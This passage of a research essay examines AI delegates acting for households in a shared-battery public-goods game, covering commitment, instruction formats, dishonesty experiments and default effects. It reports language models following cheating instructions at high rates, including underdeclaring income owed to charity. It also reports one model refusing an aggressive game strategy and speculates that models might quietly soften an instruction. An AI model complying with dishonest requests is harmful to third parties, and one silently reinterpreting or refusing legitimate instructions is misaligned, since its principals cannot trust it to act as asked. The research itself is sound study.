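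Tennenholtz also proves that visible programs can sustain many other outcomes, including unequal ones. Any outcome the players could produce by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, can be stable if each gets at least what the other can't prevent them from getting, which here is 1 point. For example, a shared program could tell downstairs always to share and upstairs to share half the time. Upstairs would average 4 points and downstairs 1.5. Even a selfish downstairs household would accept this seemingly generous policy, because any other program would get it at most 1 point.

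A visible policy is therefore weak evidence of what a household wants. A selfish household might choose "share only with an identical program" to get 3 points instead of 1. A conditional cooperator might choose it because it describes what they want. Even a household that would happily share with anyone might choose it, because a selfish neighbour would be tempted to hold back if it chose "always share", and the two households would then get 5 points between them instead of 6.

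If the policies were hidden, the selfish household would hold back, the generous one would share, and the conditional cooperator would do whatever it expected its neighbour to do. Hidden policies therefore reveal more about wishes, at least on a single evening. Over a winter, the neighbours can see each night's contributions in the log and respond to them, so even a hidden policy can be partly strategic.

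### The value of binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that people can gain in a negotiation by giving up some of their freedom to choose, as long as the other side knows about it and believes it. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) summarises his argument and its main danger, which is that if both sides bind themselves without knowing what the other has done, they may make incompatible demands and reach no agreement.

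A delegate is one way to do this. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives an example in which the proposer in an ultimatum game can offer $1 and keep $5, or offer $5 and keep $1. A responder who decides in person will accept $1, so the proposer offers $1. If the responder instead hires a delegate who is paid only for refusing the low offer or accepting the high one, a proposer who knows about this contract will offer $5.

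The responder's policy is to refuse $1, yet he would rather have $1 than nothing. A designer who took the policy as a statement of his wishes would wrongly conclude that he prefers nothing. Likewise, a household that threatens to stop sharing with a free-rider may prefer to keep sharing if the threat fails.

### When nobody can see the instructions

A threat shouldn't change the other side's behaviour if they never hear about it. According to Koçkesen and Ok, Michael Katz formalised this in 1991 by showing that hidden contracts don't change a game's Nash equilibria. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.) In the households' one-evening game, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to hold back.

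*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes exceptions in other games, where delegating is a useful commitment even though nobody can observe it and the players could have played for themselves. The benefit depends on whether the principal gives the delegate instructions or incentives, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely others are to observe the delegation. A household's standing policy is an instruction, its game repeats every evening, and a neighbour might see the settings. A hidden policy could therefore still be strategic, so a manufacturer can't assume that keeping policies private is enough to reveal what people want.

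Koçkesen and Ok consider a case in between, where the proposer can see that the responder has hired a delegate but can't see the contract. The proposer may reason that nobody would pay for a delegate who accepts $1, so this one must be going to refuse it. That inference depends on the responder having chosen to pay for the delegate. If the landlord installed the same delegate in all four flats, the neighbours couldn't infer anything about its instructions from the fact that someone has one.

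*Unobservable contracts as precommitments* shows that hidden contracts can also help both sides when both can delegate and the players move in turn. But the cooperative outcome must already be a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Mutual sharing in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma isn't one, so the result doesn't apply to the two households.

A hidden delegate can weaken a negotiator's position. In an ultimatum game experiment reported in *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) found that responders who used an unobserved delegate got a smaller share, because proposers expected the delegate to be more willing to accept tough offers. According to Chlaß and Miettinen, delegation helped whichever side used it when the other side could see the delegate's incentives.

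### Do people really choose policies for effect?

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers varied only whether a commitment was visible. In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, Poulsen and Roos (2009) had pairs of players each demand a share of 100 points. If the demands added up to more than 100, neither player got anything. Player A demanded first, and player B decided beforehand whether to see that demand.

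B can be exploited if A knows that B will look at A's demand. A can then demand 99, since B will do best to take the last point. If A knows that B won't look, an even split is the obvious choice for both. B chose not to look 70.7 percent of the time when A could observe that decision, but only 18.2 percent of the time when A couldn't.

People learned this gradually. When the decision was visible, fewer than 40 percent of B players avoided the information in the first of 15 rounds, but more than 85 percent did towards the end. A household that has just moved in might therefore choose a policy that reflects its wishes fairly directly, then replace it with a more strategic one as it learns how the neighbours respond. However, the experiment was about bargaining rather than public goods, and B could commit only by staying uninformed.

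People don't always push a visible commitment as far as they could. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs divide €12. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, responders could announce a binding minimum before the proposer made an offer. A selfish responder should have demanded €10, but most demanded an even split or a little more. After some practice, nearly all pairs reached agreement. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the results, so a visible policy can express a sense of fairness even when it works as a threat.

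Company owners in *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000) also used commitment less than theory predicts. They could give their managers a sales bonus, which in theory would make competitors compete less aggressively, but they rarely did. This was reasonable, because the managers didn't respond to the contracts as predicted. People will probably choose policies to influence others' behavior only if they see that doing so works.

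If neighbours can see only what a household says about its policy, the household may also lie. *Lying about Delegation* examined a version of the ultimatum game in which proposers could leave the offer to a third party and tell the responder whether they had done so. Responders couldn't check, and some proposers made the offer themselves but claimed to have delegated it. A household could similarly blame its delegate's "automatic settings" for a low contribution it had chosen itself. Letting neighbours read the actual policy would prevent this lie, but it would again give the household a reason to write the policy to influence them.

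### Committing to a delegate that may be wrong

Commitment can also protect a plan from its owner's mistakes, even if nobody else sees the commitment. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024) studied this with a computer model in *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma is better*. Simulated players in groups of six play the same collective-risk game as the participants in Fernández Domingos and colleagues' experiment, and each intends to follow one of the five ready-made strategies from that experiment. Over time, players tend to copy others who have earned more.

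The model compares three ways of making mistakes, all with the same error probability. Players who act for themselves may slip in any round. Players who program an agent may get any of its four settings wrong, and players who choose a ready-made agent may pick the wrong one of the five. The agents themselves never make mistakes, and nobody can correct the agents during the game.

If each choice has a 10 percent chance of error, a player acting alone has a 65 percent chance of making at least one mistake in ten rounds. A player who programs an agent has a 34 percent chance of getting at least one setting wrong, and a player who picks an agent has a 10 percent chance of picking the wrong one. A wrong agent stays wrong for the whole game, but it may not change how much the player gives. For example, if everyone else gives 2 units a round, someone who meant to pick "always give 2" but got the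 reciprocal or compensating agent will give the same amount.

Mistakes made groups less successful in every version of the model, but delegation often reduced the damage. Groups that programmed agents reached the target more often than groups that played for themselves as long as the error probability was below about 16 percent. Groups with ready-made agents kept this advantage up to about 45 percent. According to Terrucha and colleagues, the main reason is that even a few mistakes during play let the strategy of giving nothing spread quickly.

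Groups that reached the target more often didn't always contribute more. Programmed agents raised contributions only up to an error probability of about 10 percent, and ready-made agents only up to about 18 percent. In groups of four, the size of the building in the battery example, this range was too small to show up in the results. The advantage in reaching the target was more robust, although the exact limits depended on group size and other assumptions.

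When simulated players could choose whether to delegate, most delegated to programmed agents at error probabilities up to about 9 percent and to ready-made agents at up to about 38 percent. Human participants, by contrast, said they were more open to agents they had configured themselves. The model leaves out people's wish for control, which may matter more to them than avoiding mistakes.

The assumption of equal error rates may be the hardest to defend. Terrucha and colleagues chose it because no experimental evidence supported a specific alternative. If a household rarely makes a mistake when entering a single number but often misunderstands a conditional rule, it could do better by acting for itself. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* calls the model a "tentative explanation" of why groups with agents succeed more often. In the model, a group succeeds if it reaches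 the target, even if a member who wanted to give 2 units a round ended up giving 4. A delegate that fails to do what its principal wanted can therefore be better for the group than one that does.

### Should the delegate be able to ask?

An agent that can always ask its principal gives up some bargaining power. In the example by Koçkesen and Ok, hiring a tough delegate helps the responder only because he can't change the contract once the game has begun. If the delegate could phone him about a $1 offer, he would tell it to accept, since $1 is better than nothing. The proposer would expect this and offer $1 from the start, so being reachable would cost the responder $4.

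It also gives the neighbours someone to pressure. Pleading won't change a fixed policy, but they can appeal to the household whenever its delegate is about to refuse them. Some of what they say may be worth hearing, for instance that their boiler has broken. A delegate that blocks all appeals protects the household from manipulation but also keeps it from learning facts that would change its mind.

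A delegate that can't check with its principal may keep following a policy the principal has abandoned. Suppose downstairs once holds back by mistake and the upstairs delegate stops sharing for good, but the upstairs household forgives them the next morning. With the original battery payoffs, each household loses 12 units an evening, or 360 units over 30 evenings, even though neither wants the threat carried out.

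A notice period of, say, seven evenings could be a reasonable compromise. A neighbour who applied pressure would gain nothing from it that night, and each household would lose at most 84 units to an abandoned policy. But a patient neighbour could still press for a change the following week, and a household with a newborn may need its heating immediately. Nobody appears to have tested this in a shared-resource game. The delay would be most useful for threats and promises that neighbours rely on. A household that gains nothing from being bound should be able to change its policy at once.

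### Asking for the wish and the strategy separately

A settings page could let a household state separately which result it would like for the whole building, with everyone's contributions and payoffs shown, and how its delegate should deal with neighbours who may want something else. A household that answers "everyone gives 20" and "share only if they do" wants cooperation and is protecting itself. Another household might prefer "the others give 20 and we give nothing" but choose the same rule only because it can't get that result.

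The answer about the building has no consequences, so people may choose whatever makes them look good. Researchers could occasionally pick one household at random and, with everyone's agreement in advance, carry out its preferred result for an evening. Each household would then have a reason to answer truthfully, though perhaps only about what it wants when it can decide for everybody.

There seems to be no direct test of whether asking this separately reveals people's wishes. The nearest evidence, from *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game*, is about how intermediaries respond. Proposers either set limits on what a human intermediary could offer or stated the offer they would have liked to make. The limits and the stated preferences had similar effects once the researchers accounted for offers that the limits ruled out. People acting for others may therefore read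 a negotiating limit as a wish, which is the confusion that separate questions are meant to prevent.

Varying disclosure has better evidence behind it, since Poulsen and Roos found such a large difference between visible and hidden commitments. A manufacturer could truthfully tell half its test households that neighbours will see their policy, and the other half that they won't. If 60 percent of the first half and 25 percent of the second choose a conditional rule, visibility accounts for the difference of 35 percentage points. This shows how common strategic choices are, but not which households made them.

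Some of that difference could come from wanting to look good. A third group could help to separate this motive from bargaining if its neighbours saw the policies only after the last evening, when they could no longer respond. Bargaining would be the likelier reason for the difference if this group chose much the same policies as the households whose policies stayed hidden. If its choices were instead like those of the households whose policies were visible from the start, wanting to look good would be the likelier reason.

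## Should people give rules, goals or written instructions?

Even a household that knows what it wants and isn't trying to influence its neighbours has to tell its agent in some form. It can fill in a rule for each case, set a dial between two goals, or write an instruction. In die-rolling experiments by Köbis and colleagues, the form greatly affected what people asked for.

### Ten die rolls

Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which totaled 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people in the United States to one of four ways of reporting.

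| Who or what reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered a number after each roll | about 95% |
| A machine with explicit rules | Entered a report for each of the six possible rolls | about 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | about 50% |
| A machine with a goal | Set a seven-notch dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

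Köbis and colleagues had expected people to cheat more when they gave examples or set the dial, but not when they gave rules. To cheat through rules, a person has to enter the lie openly, for instance by putting a 6 beside a roll of 2. Even so, about a quarter of the people who gave rules asked for dishonest reports.

In this experiment, everyone in the last three groups had to delegate to the machine. In another, with 801 participants, people in those groups could either delegate or report for themselves. About half delegated, and the proportion of them who were honest was almost the same as when people had to delegate. If dishonest people had been especially keen to delegate, that proportion should have been lower.

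The figure for the dial needs careful reading because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have been honest 14 percent of the time. Moving it one notch from full accuracy counted as partial cheating, even though this would have earned only about 4 extra cents if the notches were evenly spaced. But random choice doesn't explain the result. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated did so to the fullest extent, whereas random settings would produce one in six. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the size of the reports instead of counting honest people.

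These experiments measured honesty, not cooperation. The researchers supplied the money, so cheating took nothing from other participants. Each roll had one correct report, whereas there is no correct amount for a household to contribute to the battery, and a household that contributes nothing isn't lying to anyone. Köbis and colleagues point out that their tasks have no social component. In the games by de Melo and colleagues, people who gave an agent explicit instructions made slightly fairer offers than people who acted directly, which is another reason not to apply the 15 percent to households. The reason people asked for different things with different forms may be more general.

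### Asking without saying so

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. With the dial, people can get dishonest reports without specifying one. With rules, they have to specify the dishonest report themselves, and examples fall somewhere in between.

People can use human agents in the same way. In experiments by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), principals tended to pick agents who shared little, and recipients got much less than when principals decided for themselves, in many cases close to nothing. The principals who hired agents never had to name a low amount. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let principals choose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. Principals preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

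A battery app that offers ready-made delegates called "Saver", "Balanced" and "Good Neighbour" would give households the same excuse, since a household that picks "Saver" has only expressed a preference for saving.

Blaming an AI delegate for a low contribution may ease a household's own conscience more than it placates the neighbours. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom how appropriate others would find 11 ways of splitting £10. Participants rated offers as less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf than when the person made them directly, although the most common answer was the same in both cases. In a further experiment, participants considered it more appropriate to refuse a machine's offer than a person's. A household that blames its delegate could therefore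 meet more resentment than one that admits the choice was its own.

### Does the dial reveal a wish or license one?

The dial was assigned at random, so the two groups were probably equally honest to begin with. Perhaps people had wanted to cheat all along but were ashamed to do it by hand. Or perhaps most of them wanted to be honest, and the dial let them take money in a way they would disown if they saw exactly what they had asked for. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), whom Köbis and colleagues cite on this mechanism, favour the first, more cynical view in the subtitle of their paper on "moral wiggle room", where they call the preference for fairness "illusory".

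Köbis and colleagues found that people delegated at similar rates whether they instructed the machine with rules (53 percent), examples (51 percent) or a dial (50 percent). The researchers had predicted that more people would delegate with examples or a dial. The result counts against the idea that people were looking for an excuse, though people may still take advantage of one they would not have sought out.

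Participants' later answers don't settle the matter. The researchers asked about guilt and responsibility but found no clear pattern. In later experiments with written instructions, 74 percent of participants, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future. They may have been uncomfortable with what they had asked for, or simply wanted to stay in control.

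A more direct test would show people the ten reports their dial setting had produced and let them change any of them before payment. If most people kept the inflated reports, it would show that they had wanted them, whereas if most corrected them, it would show that the dial had allowed inflation they don't endorse. But people may correct a report because they are embarrassed in front of a researcher, so the test would need to be as private as possible.

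Embarrassment can distort the battery settings too. A household that has thought it over and wants to contribute nothing might hesitate to type "0" on a page its neighbours can read, and enter 5 instead. An explicit form may therefore make people more generous than they want to be, just as a vague one may make them more selfish. The unwanted generosity is easy to miss because it raises contributions.

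### A slider that jumps

An honest household can also misjudge what effect a goal will have. In the die-rolling experiment, the dial set a target total between 35 and 60, and the program changed randomly chosen reports until they added up to that total. A small turn of the dial had a small effect, but this isn't true of a battery slider that sets how much the delegate cares about the neighbours.

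Suppose the slider sets a weight $w$. At 0 the delegate ignores the neighbours' payoffs, and at 1 it counts each neighbour's payoff as much as its owner's. It then chooses the contribution that makes

$$\pi_{\text{owner}} + w\,(\pi_1 + \pi_2 + \pi_3)$$

as large as possible, where the three payoffs in brackets are the neighbours'. Each unit it releases still costs the owner 0.6 on balance, while each of the three neighbours gains 0.4, which the delegate counts as $1.2w$ in total. Releasing the unit is therefore worthwhile only if

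$$w > \frac{1-0.4}{0.4 \times 3} = 0.5.$$

Every unit has the same effect on the household and its neighbours, so the delegate releases either all 20 or none. Moving the slider from 0.45 to 0.55 takes a household from giving nothing to giving everything, which leaves it 12 worse off each evening and each neighbour 8 better off. Moving it from 0.55 to 1 changes nothing. Few users would foresee either result. At 0.5, a natural setting for a household that thinks a neighbour should count half as much as itself, every contribution from 0 to 20 scores the same, so the outcome depends on how the manufacturer's program breaks ties.

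The contribution can jump even if nobody touches the slider. Suppose electricity is cheaper one evening, so a released unit saves the building 1.4 instead of 1.6. Each household's share is then 0.35, the threshold rises to about 0.62, and a delegate set to 0.55 gives nothing. That delegate gives 20 units when the saving per unit is above about 1.51 and none below that. The household may well want to give less when each unit saves less, but it probably doesn't want to swing between 20 and 0 from one evening to the next.

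People also can't use the slider to say that they want to do their share if others do theirs. The threshold doesn't depend on what the neighbours contribute, so a delegate set to 0.55 will give 20 units an evening to three households that give nothing, leaving its owner with 8.

The jump depends on assuming that every unit a household keeps is equally valuable. In reality, the first few might heat the water and the last few might do very little. If the value of a kept unit falls steadily from 2 for the first to almost nothing for the twentieth, the average is still 1. But the delegate now contributes units until the next one would be worth more at home than the $0.4 + 1.2w$ it is worth in the reserve. It contributes $4 + 12w$ units, or 9.4 at a setting of 0.45 and 10.6 at 0.55. A manufacturer could make its slider change the contribution gradually like this, but only if it knows roughly what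 energy is worth to each household. It could also label each position with its result, such as "about 10 units on an ordinary evening", so that the household can check the number instead of guessing the effect of a weight.

### What happens to a written request

Köbis and colleagues also asked 390 people to write instructions for the die-rolling task, one set for a person and one for a chatbot. The writers said that 25 percent of their instructions asked for cheating, about the same share as among people who had entered explicit rules. Independent raters put the share at 40 percent. They disagreed mainly about partial cheating, which raters saw in 25 percent of the instructions and writers in only 10 percent. Some writers may have played down what they had asked for, and the raters may have misread unclear instructions.

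The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The human agents earned more when they matched the writer's intentions more closely. Both kinds of agent carried out more than 96 percent of the honest requests, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. When the writer wanted as much cheating as possible, GPT-4 complied 93 percent of the time and people 42 percent.

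The machine is clearly the better delegate for a household that wants its instruction followed, but a person who might refuse gives some protection to anyone the instruction would harm. Köbis and colleagues tried to restore that protection by adding ethical messages. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 usually continued unless the message explicitly forbade false reports and appeared at the end of the user's instruction. These models date from 2023 or 2024, and current ones may respond differently.

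The researchers repeated the experiment with a task in which cheating hurt someone. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and paid a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. They wanted machines to declare slightly less of their income than they wanted human agents to declare (82.9 percent compared with 85.0 percent). GPT-4 carried out 61 percent of requests for full cheating, while human agents carried out 26 percent.

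Agents were least accurate when people wanted something between all and nothing. When writers wanted to hide only part of their income, both human and machine agents declared all of it about six times in ten. Many people who want to cooperate also want something in between, such as giving slightly less than their neighbours or helping only occasionally. If written instructions lose this nuance, an agent might be accurate for households that want to give everything or nothing but unreliable for the rest.

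Another problem is that some people write instructions that make no sense. The tax experiment's results don't show this, because after removing suspected bots, the researchers excluded 257 of the remaining 952 participants for writing such instructions. Most of them had misunderstood the task and asked the agent to work out the tax or change the tax rate. A manufacturer has to serve such customers too, and its agent will respond in some way to whatever they write.

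### "Be fair but don't be a pushover"

Even a household that understands the battery perfectly may write a sentence that leaves the important case open. "Be fair but don't be a pushover" could reasonably mean at least three things:

| Meaning | The other three gave 20, 20 and 20 | They gave 20, 20 and 0 | They gave 0, 0 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the full share as long as most neighbours do | 20 | 20 | 0 |
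| Match the neighbours' average | 20 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Give only if everyone else does | 20 | 0 | 0 |

All three lead the delegate to act the same way when every neighbour gives or none does. They can lead it to act differently when only some give, which is when the household will care what it does.

A language model has to fill this gap, and models differ in how they tend to do it. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) found that GPT-4o cooperated more than people and hardly reacted to changes in payoffs, while *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning ability made models less cooperative in public goods games. The household's instruction could therefore lead to a different contribution after a software update, even if nobody has edited the sentence.

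*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) tested instructions similar to "be fair, but don't be a pushover". The researchers described an attitude to models and had them write a strategy for the prisoner's dilemma, which another model turned into code. The models produced strategies from game theory even when the researchers disguised the game as an ordinary situation. In one version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently refused to write an aggressive strategy. A cautious model might similarly act on "be fair" and play down "don't be a pushover", which would be less obvious to the household than a refusal.

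Describing the person instead of the policy doesn't solve the problem. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), participants could delegate decisions in five two-player games to ChatGPT. Before they knew what the games were, some participants answered seven either-or questions about their preferences, such as fairness or efficiency and selfishness or altruism. The resulting prompt, published in the study's 2024 preprint, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, told ChatGPT to pretend to be a person with those preferences. But knowing that someone prefers fairness to efficiency and selfishness to altruism, for example, gives ChatGPT very little information about how to treat a free-rider.

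These profiles changed little. Participants delegated 39 percent of decisions with a profile and 40 percent without one. They cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma when ChatGPT decided for the other player (49 percent) than when a person did (56 percent), and profiles did not reverse the overall loss in payoffs. On a scale from 0 to 4, participants rated how well ChatGPT represented the other person at 1.54 without a profile and 1.94 with one, still no better than neutral. These ratings came from the people facing ChatGPT, so they don't show whether the principals felt well represented.

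Participants delegated 41 percent of the time when the other player couldn't find out, and 38 percent when the other player could. Dvorak and colleagues suggest that people expected a bad reaction to open delegation. They also suggest that some may have delegated to avoid blame for selfish choices, though delegating also spared them from writing a justification.

In a pilot with real goods, the prices people named affected the results more than the bargaining style they asked for. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had Claude interview 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then used instructions based on these interviews to bargain with one another, without consulting the employees again. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining got about $6 more per item than those who asked for a friendly approach, but almost all of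 the difference came from their higher asking prices, and the remaining effect was not statistically significant. The agents could follow style instructions; one bargained as a down-on-his-luck cowboy, as instructed. This was a market among volunteers from one company, not a social dilemma, but it suggests that an instruction such as "don't be a pushover" may affect how a delegate phrases its messages more than how many units it gives.

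People also differ in how well they write instructions. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) compared ordinary negotiations with negotiations between agents following instructions that people had written. If anything, results varied more in the agent negotiations, and part of the variation came from what the researchers call machine fluency, the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own objective. If this holds for the battery, a contribution of 0 might come from a selfish household or from one that writes poor instructions.

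### Restating the sentence as cases

A delegate could turn a written instruction into a few concrete cases and ask the household to approve them before the policy takes effect. For "be fair but don't be a pushover", one question would separate the three meanings: "If two neighbours give 20 and one gives nothing, how much should we give?" A slider could work the same way, by showing what the delegate would contribute tonight and on an evening when electricity is cheaper.

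This would help with several of the problems above. Someone who had approved "give 0 when the others each give 20" would find it hard to claim a misunderstanding. A participant who had asked the agent to change the tax rate would probably have noticed the mistake after seeing an example, and someone who wanted to hide part of their income could have named the amount.

No study seems to have directly tested having people approve restated cases. Köbis and colleagues came close when they showed participants their written instructions again and asked what they had meant the agent to report for each of ten rolls. The researchers used the answers to classify the instructions and to pay the human agents, but didn't give the answers to the agents as corrections. If they had, they could have measured how many errors the cases prevent.

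The cases help only if the delegate has to follow them. If a language model drafts the cases but later sets each night's contribution from the original sentence, it may do something the household never approved. It would be safer to store the approved cases as rules and use the sentence only where no rule applies. The sentence is still useful because it can show why the household chose those amounts. "We don't want to be taken advantage of" helps a delegate treat a neighbour whose boiler has broken differently from one who just keeps everything.

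Restating an instruction as specific cases can also change what people ask for. Columbus and Böhm found that people who see several cases side by side think more about matching and less about sharing equally, and some households will be embarrassed to see a zero contribution spelled out, even if they were content to imply it. If the cases a household approves differ from what its sentence seemed to mean, it may have corrected a misunderstanding, or it may have changed its mind because of the question. A manufacturer could find out which by restating the instruction for only half its test households. After a month that included some free-riding, it would privately ask all of them whether they would keep what their delegate had done.

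The designer also has some influence through the choice of cases to show. If a page shows only evenings when everyone gives 20, households would approve it whichever of the three meanings they had in mind, and none of them would have decided what to do about the free-rider.

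## How much of a chosen policy is only the default?

The manufacturer usually fills in a settings page before the household sees it. If the page shows "about 10 units" and the household doesn't change it, the household's policy is 10 units. The household may have wanted 10, taken it for expert advice, or never opened the page.

### Why people leave a setting alone

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes three mechanisms behind default effects: ease, endorsement and endowment.

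Ease means that keeping the default takes less effort than changing it. An untouched setting shows only that the household hasn't yet found the change worth the trouble. A household that wants to give nothing loses 12 units an evening under a default of 20, so two minutes in the settings should soon be worth the effort, but people put such things off. Carroll, Choi and colleagues point out in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* that it can make sense to wait for a convenient day, and that people who give too much weight to the present may keep waiting long after it stops making sense. When the default pension contribution is 2 or 3 percent of pay, the median employee typically takes more than two years to change it. So a household could easily leave a setting it dislikes unchanged for a whole winter.

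Endorsement means that people read the default as a recommendation. A household that leaves the setting alone is then expressing a wish, roughly "do what the manufacturer thinks best", but it would drop that wish if it learned that the manufacturer had picked 10 arbitrarily. People seem to take defaults as advice mainly where they know little. At one company that Carroll and colleagues discuss, employees who weren't subject to automatic pension enrolment still moved their savings towards the default fund, but not towards the default contribution rate.

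Endowment means that people treat the default as something they already have, and mind losing it more than they would enjoy gaining it. A household whose default is 0 may see sharing as giving up 20 of its own units, while one whose default is 20 may see holding back as taking something from the neighbours. Both could study the page carefully and honestly say they are content. Fidelity is hardest to judge in this case, because the household endorses its policy but would have endorsed the opposite one if the manufacturer had made that the default.

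### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets, with 73,675 participants, that compared opt-in and opt-out choices. Opt-out defaults raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no choices, the average difference was 27 percentage points. If nobody rejects an option because it is the default, about 27 people in 100 would take whichever option was made the default.

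The effect varied widely. It was positive and statistically significant in 46 datasets, undetectable in ten and negative in two. It was larger for consumer purchases and, less certainly, smaller for environmental choices, and a shared home battery is partly both. Defaults also worked better when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo. The ease of keeping the default made no detectable difference, but the researchers relied on two coders' ratings of each design, and few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch. Outside the laboratory, the difficulty of switching can vary greatly. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, then began to require a notarised statement.

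An average like this will be too high if researchers tend not to publish experiments that find no effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this by testing whether the results scatter evenly around the average. One method estimated that eight studies were missing, all with large effects, and adding them raised the average to 0.80. Another found no significant unevenness. Neither result is very reassuring, because experiments with such different designs can produce an uneven scatter, or hide one, for other reasons. The literature search also ended in May 2017. The average of 0.68 summarises the published experiments but is a poor predictor of how much a default will matter on any particular settings page.

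Some newer experiments have found much smaller default effects. In the four main experiments of *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021), one of which used a nationally representative sample, defaults had a larger effect when people had little time, and a trivial effect or none when they had longer. A household that fills in the battery's settings while the installer waits will probably keep more of the defaults than one that takes its time.

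### Defaults in public goods games

Public goods experiments have produced mixed results. *Are default contributions sticky?* (Cappelletti, Mittone and Ploner, 2014) found that participants were significantly more likely to choose a suggested contribution when it was also the default. The effect didn't seem to come mainly from the information in the default or from changed expectations about other players, so effort or a shifted reference point may explain it better.

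A default can also influence people who reject it. Fosgaard and Piovesan (2015), in *Nudge for (the Public) Good*, varied the numbers pre-filled on the decision screen. Some participants saw the strategy of a free-rider and others that of a perfect conditional cooperator. The vast majority didn't adopt these numbers, but the default still affected the strategies they entered. In a later repeated game without pre-filled numbers, those who had seen the free-rider's strategy cooperated significantly less. A manufacturer that counts only unchanged settings will therefore underestimate how much its defaults influence users. Suppose a household changes a default of 0 to 8, but would have changed a default of 20 to 14. The household enters its own number in both cases, but the default accounts for the 6-unit difference between them.

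The effect may also depend on the kind of dilemma. In an experiment comparing automatic participation with automatic non-participation, people stuck to the default only partly, and only when the default was to take part. Automatic participation raised contributions in a linear game, which resembles an ordinary evening with the battery, but not in a threshold game, which has a target like the storm reserve. Perhaps people already infer an amount from a target, such as an equal share of what the group needs, so the default influences them less.

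In an experiment on climate protection, Bruns and Perino found no evidence that defaults or recommendations changed average contributions. They also found that the default worked less well for people with more motivation of their own. The default could therefore have raised some people's contributions and lowered those of the most committed, leaving the average unchanged. *Defaults and Donations* (2014), a field experiment on a donation website, found a clearer effect. The most common positive donation was whatever default amount the researchers set.

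### Why the effect may fade

A default probably matters less when people have to choose repeatedly. In most repeated games, participants must enter a number every round, so keeping the default saves them little work. After the first round, they also know what the others gave, which is more informative than the designer's suggestion, and they may use their own last contribution as a reference point instead of the default.

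An AI delegate removes most of these chances to reconsider, because nobody has to enter anything. The experiment closest to this situation ran online for ten rounds, with fixed groups of four, one decision a day, and a default contribution for anyone who didn't take part that day. Groups with a default of full contribution did better than groups with a default of zero, and showed no sign of resisting the default.

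Conditional rules can also preserve a default long after the first evening, since four exact matchers who start at the same value never leave it. The information people see by default matters too. Liu, Sonntag and Zizzo (2022), in *Information defaults in repeated public good provision*, found that cooperation declined more slowly when the default was not to see what others had contributed. Whether the battery app opens on the neighbours' log could therefore affect contributions even if the default amount stays the same.

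### Estimating who only follows the default

A manufacturer can estimate how many households follow the default even if it observes each household only once. Goldin and Reck (2018) explain how in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*. Suppose the manufacturer offers two policies, sharing all 20 units or keeping them. It randomly gives half its test households a sharing default and the other half a keeping default. It finds that 80 percent of households share when sharing is the default and 45 percent share when keeping is the default.

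The 45 percent who share despite the keeping default would presumably share under either default, and the 20 percent who keep their units despite the sharing default would presumably keep them under either. Because the manufacturer assigned the defaults at random, both percentages should hold for all the test households. The remaining 35 percent follow whichever default they are given.

| Type of household | With the sharing default | With the keeping default | Proportion |
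|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent sharer | Shares | Shares | 45% |
| Consistent keeper | Keeps | Keeps | 20% |
| Default follower | Shares | Keeps | 35% |
| Default defier | Keeps | Shares | 0% (assumed) |

The two consistent types make up 65 percent of households. Among them, the proportion who prefer sharing is

$$\frac{0.45}{0.45 + 0.20} \approx 0.69.$$

The followers' choices don't reveal what they prefer, so the percentage of all households that want to share could be anywhere from 45, if none of the followers want to, to 80, if all of them do.

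Under the sharing default, 35 of every 80 households that share are followers, so 44 percent of the sharing policies would have been keeping policies under the other default. Under the keeping default, 35 of every 55 keeping policies, or 64 percent, would have been sharing policies under the other default. The manufacturer can't tell which households these are. Checking who opened the settings doesn't help much, since a consistent sharer whose delegate already shares has no reason to open them.

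### What could go wrong with the estimate

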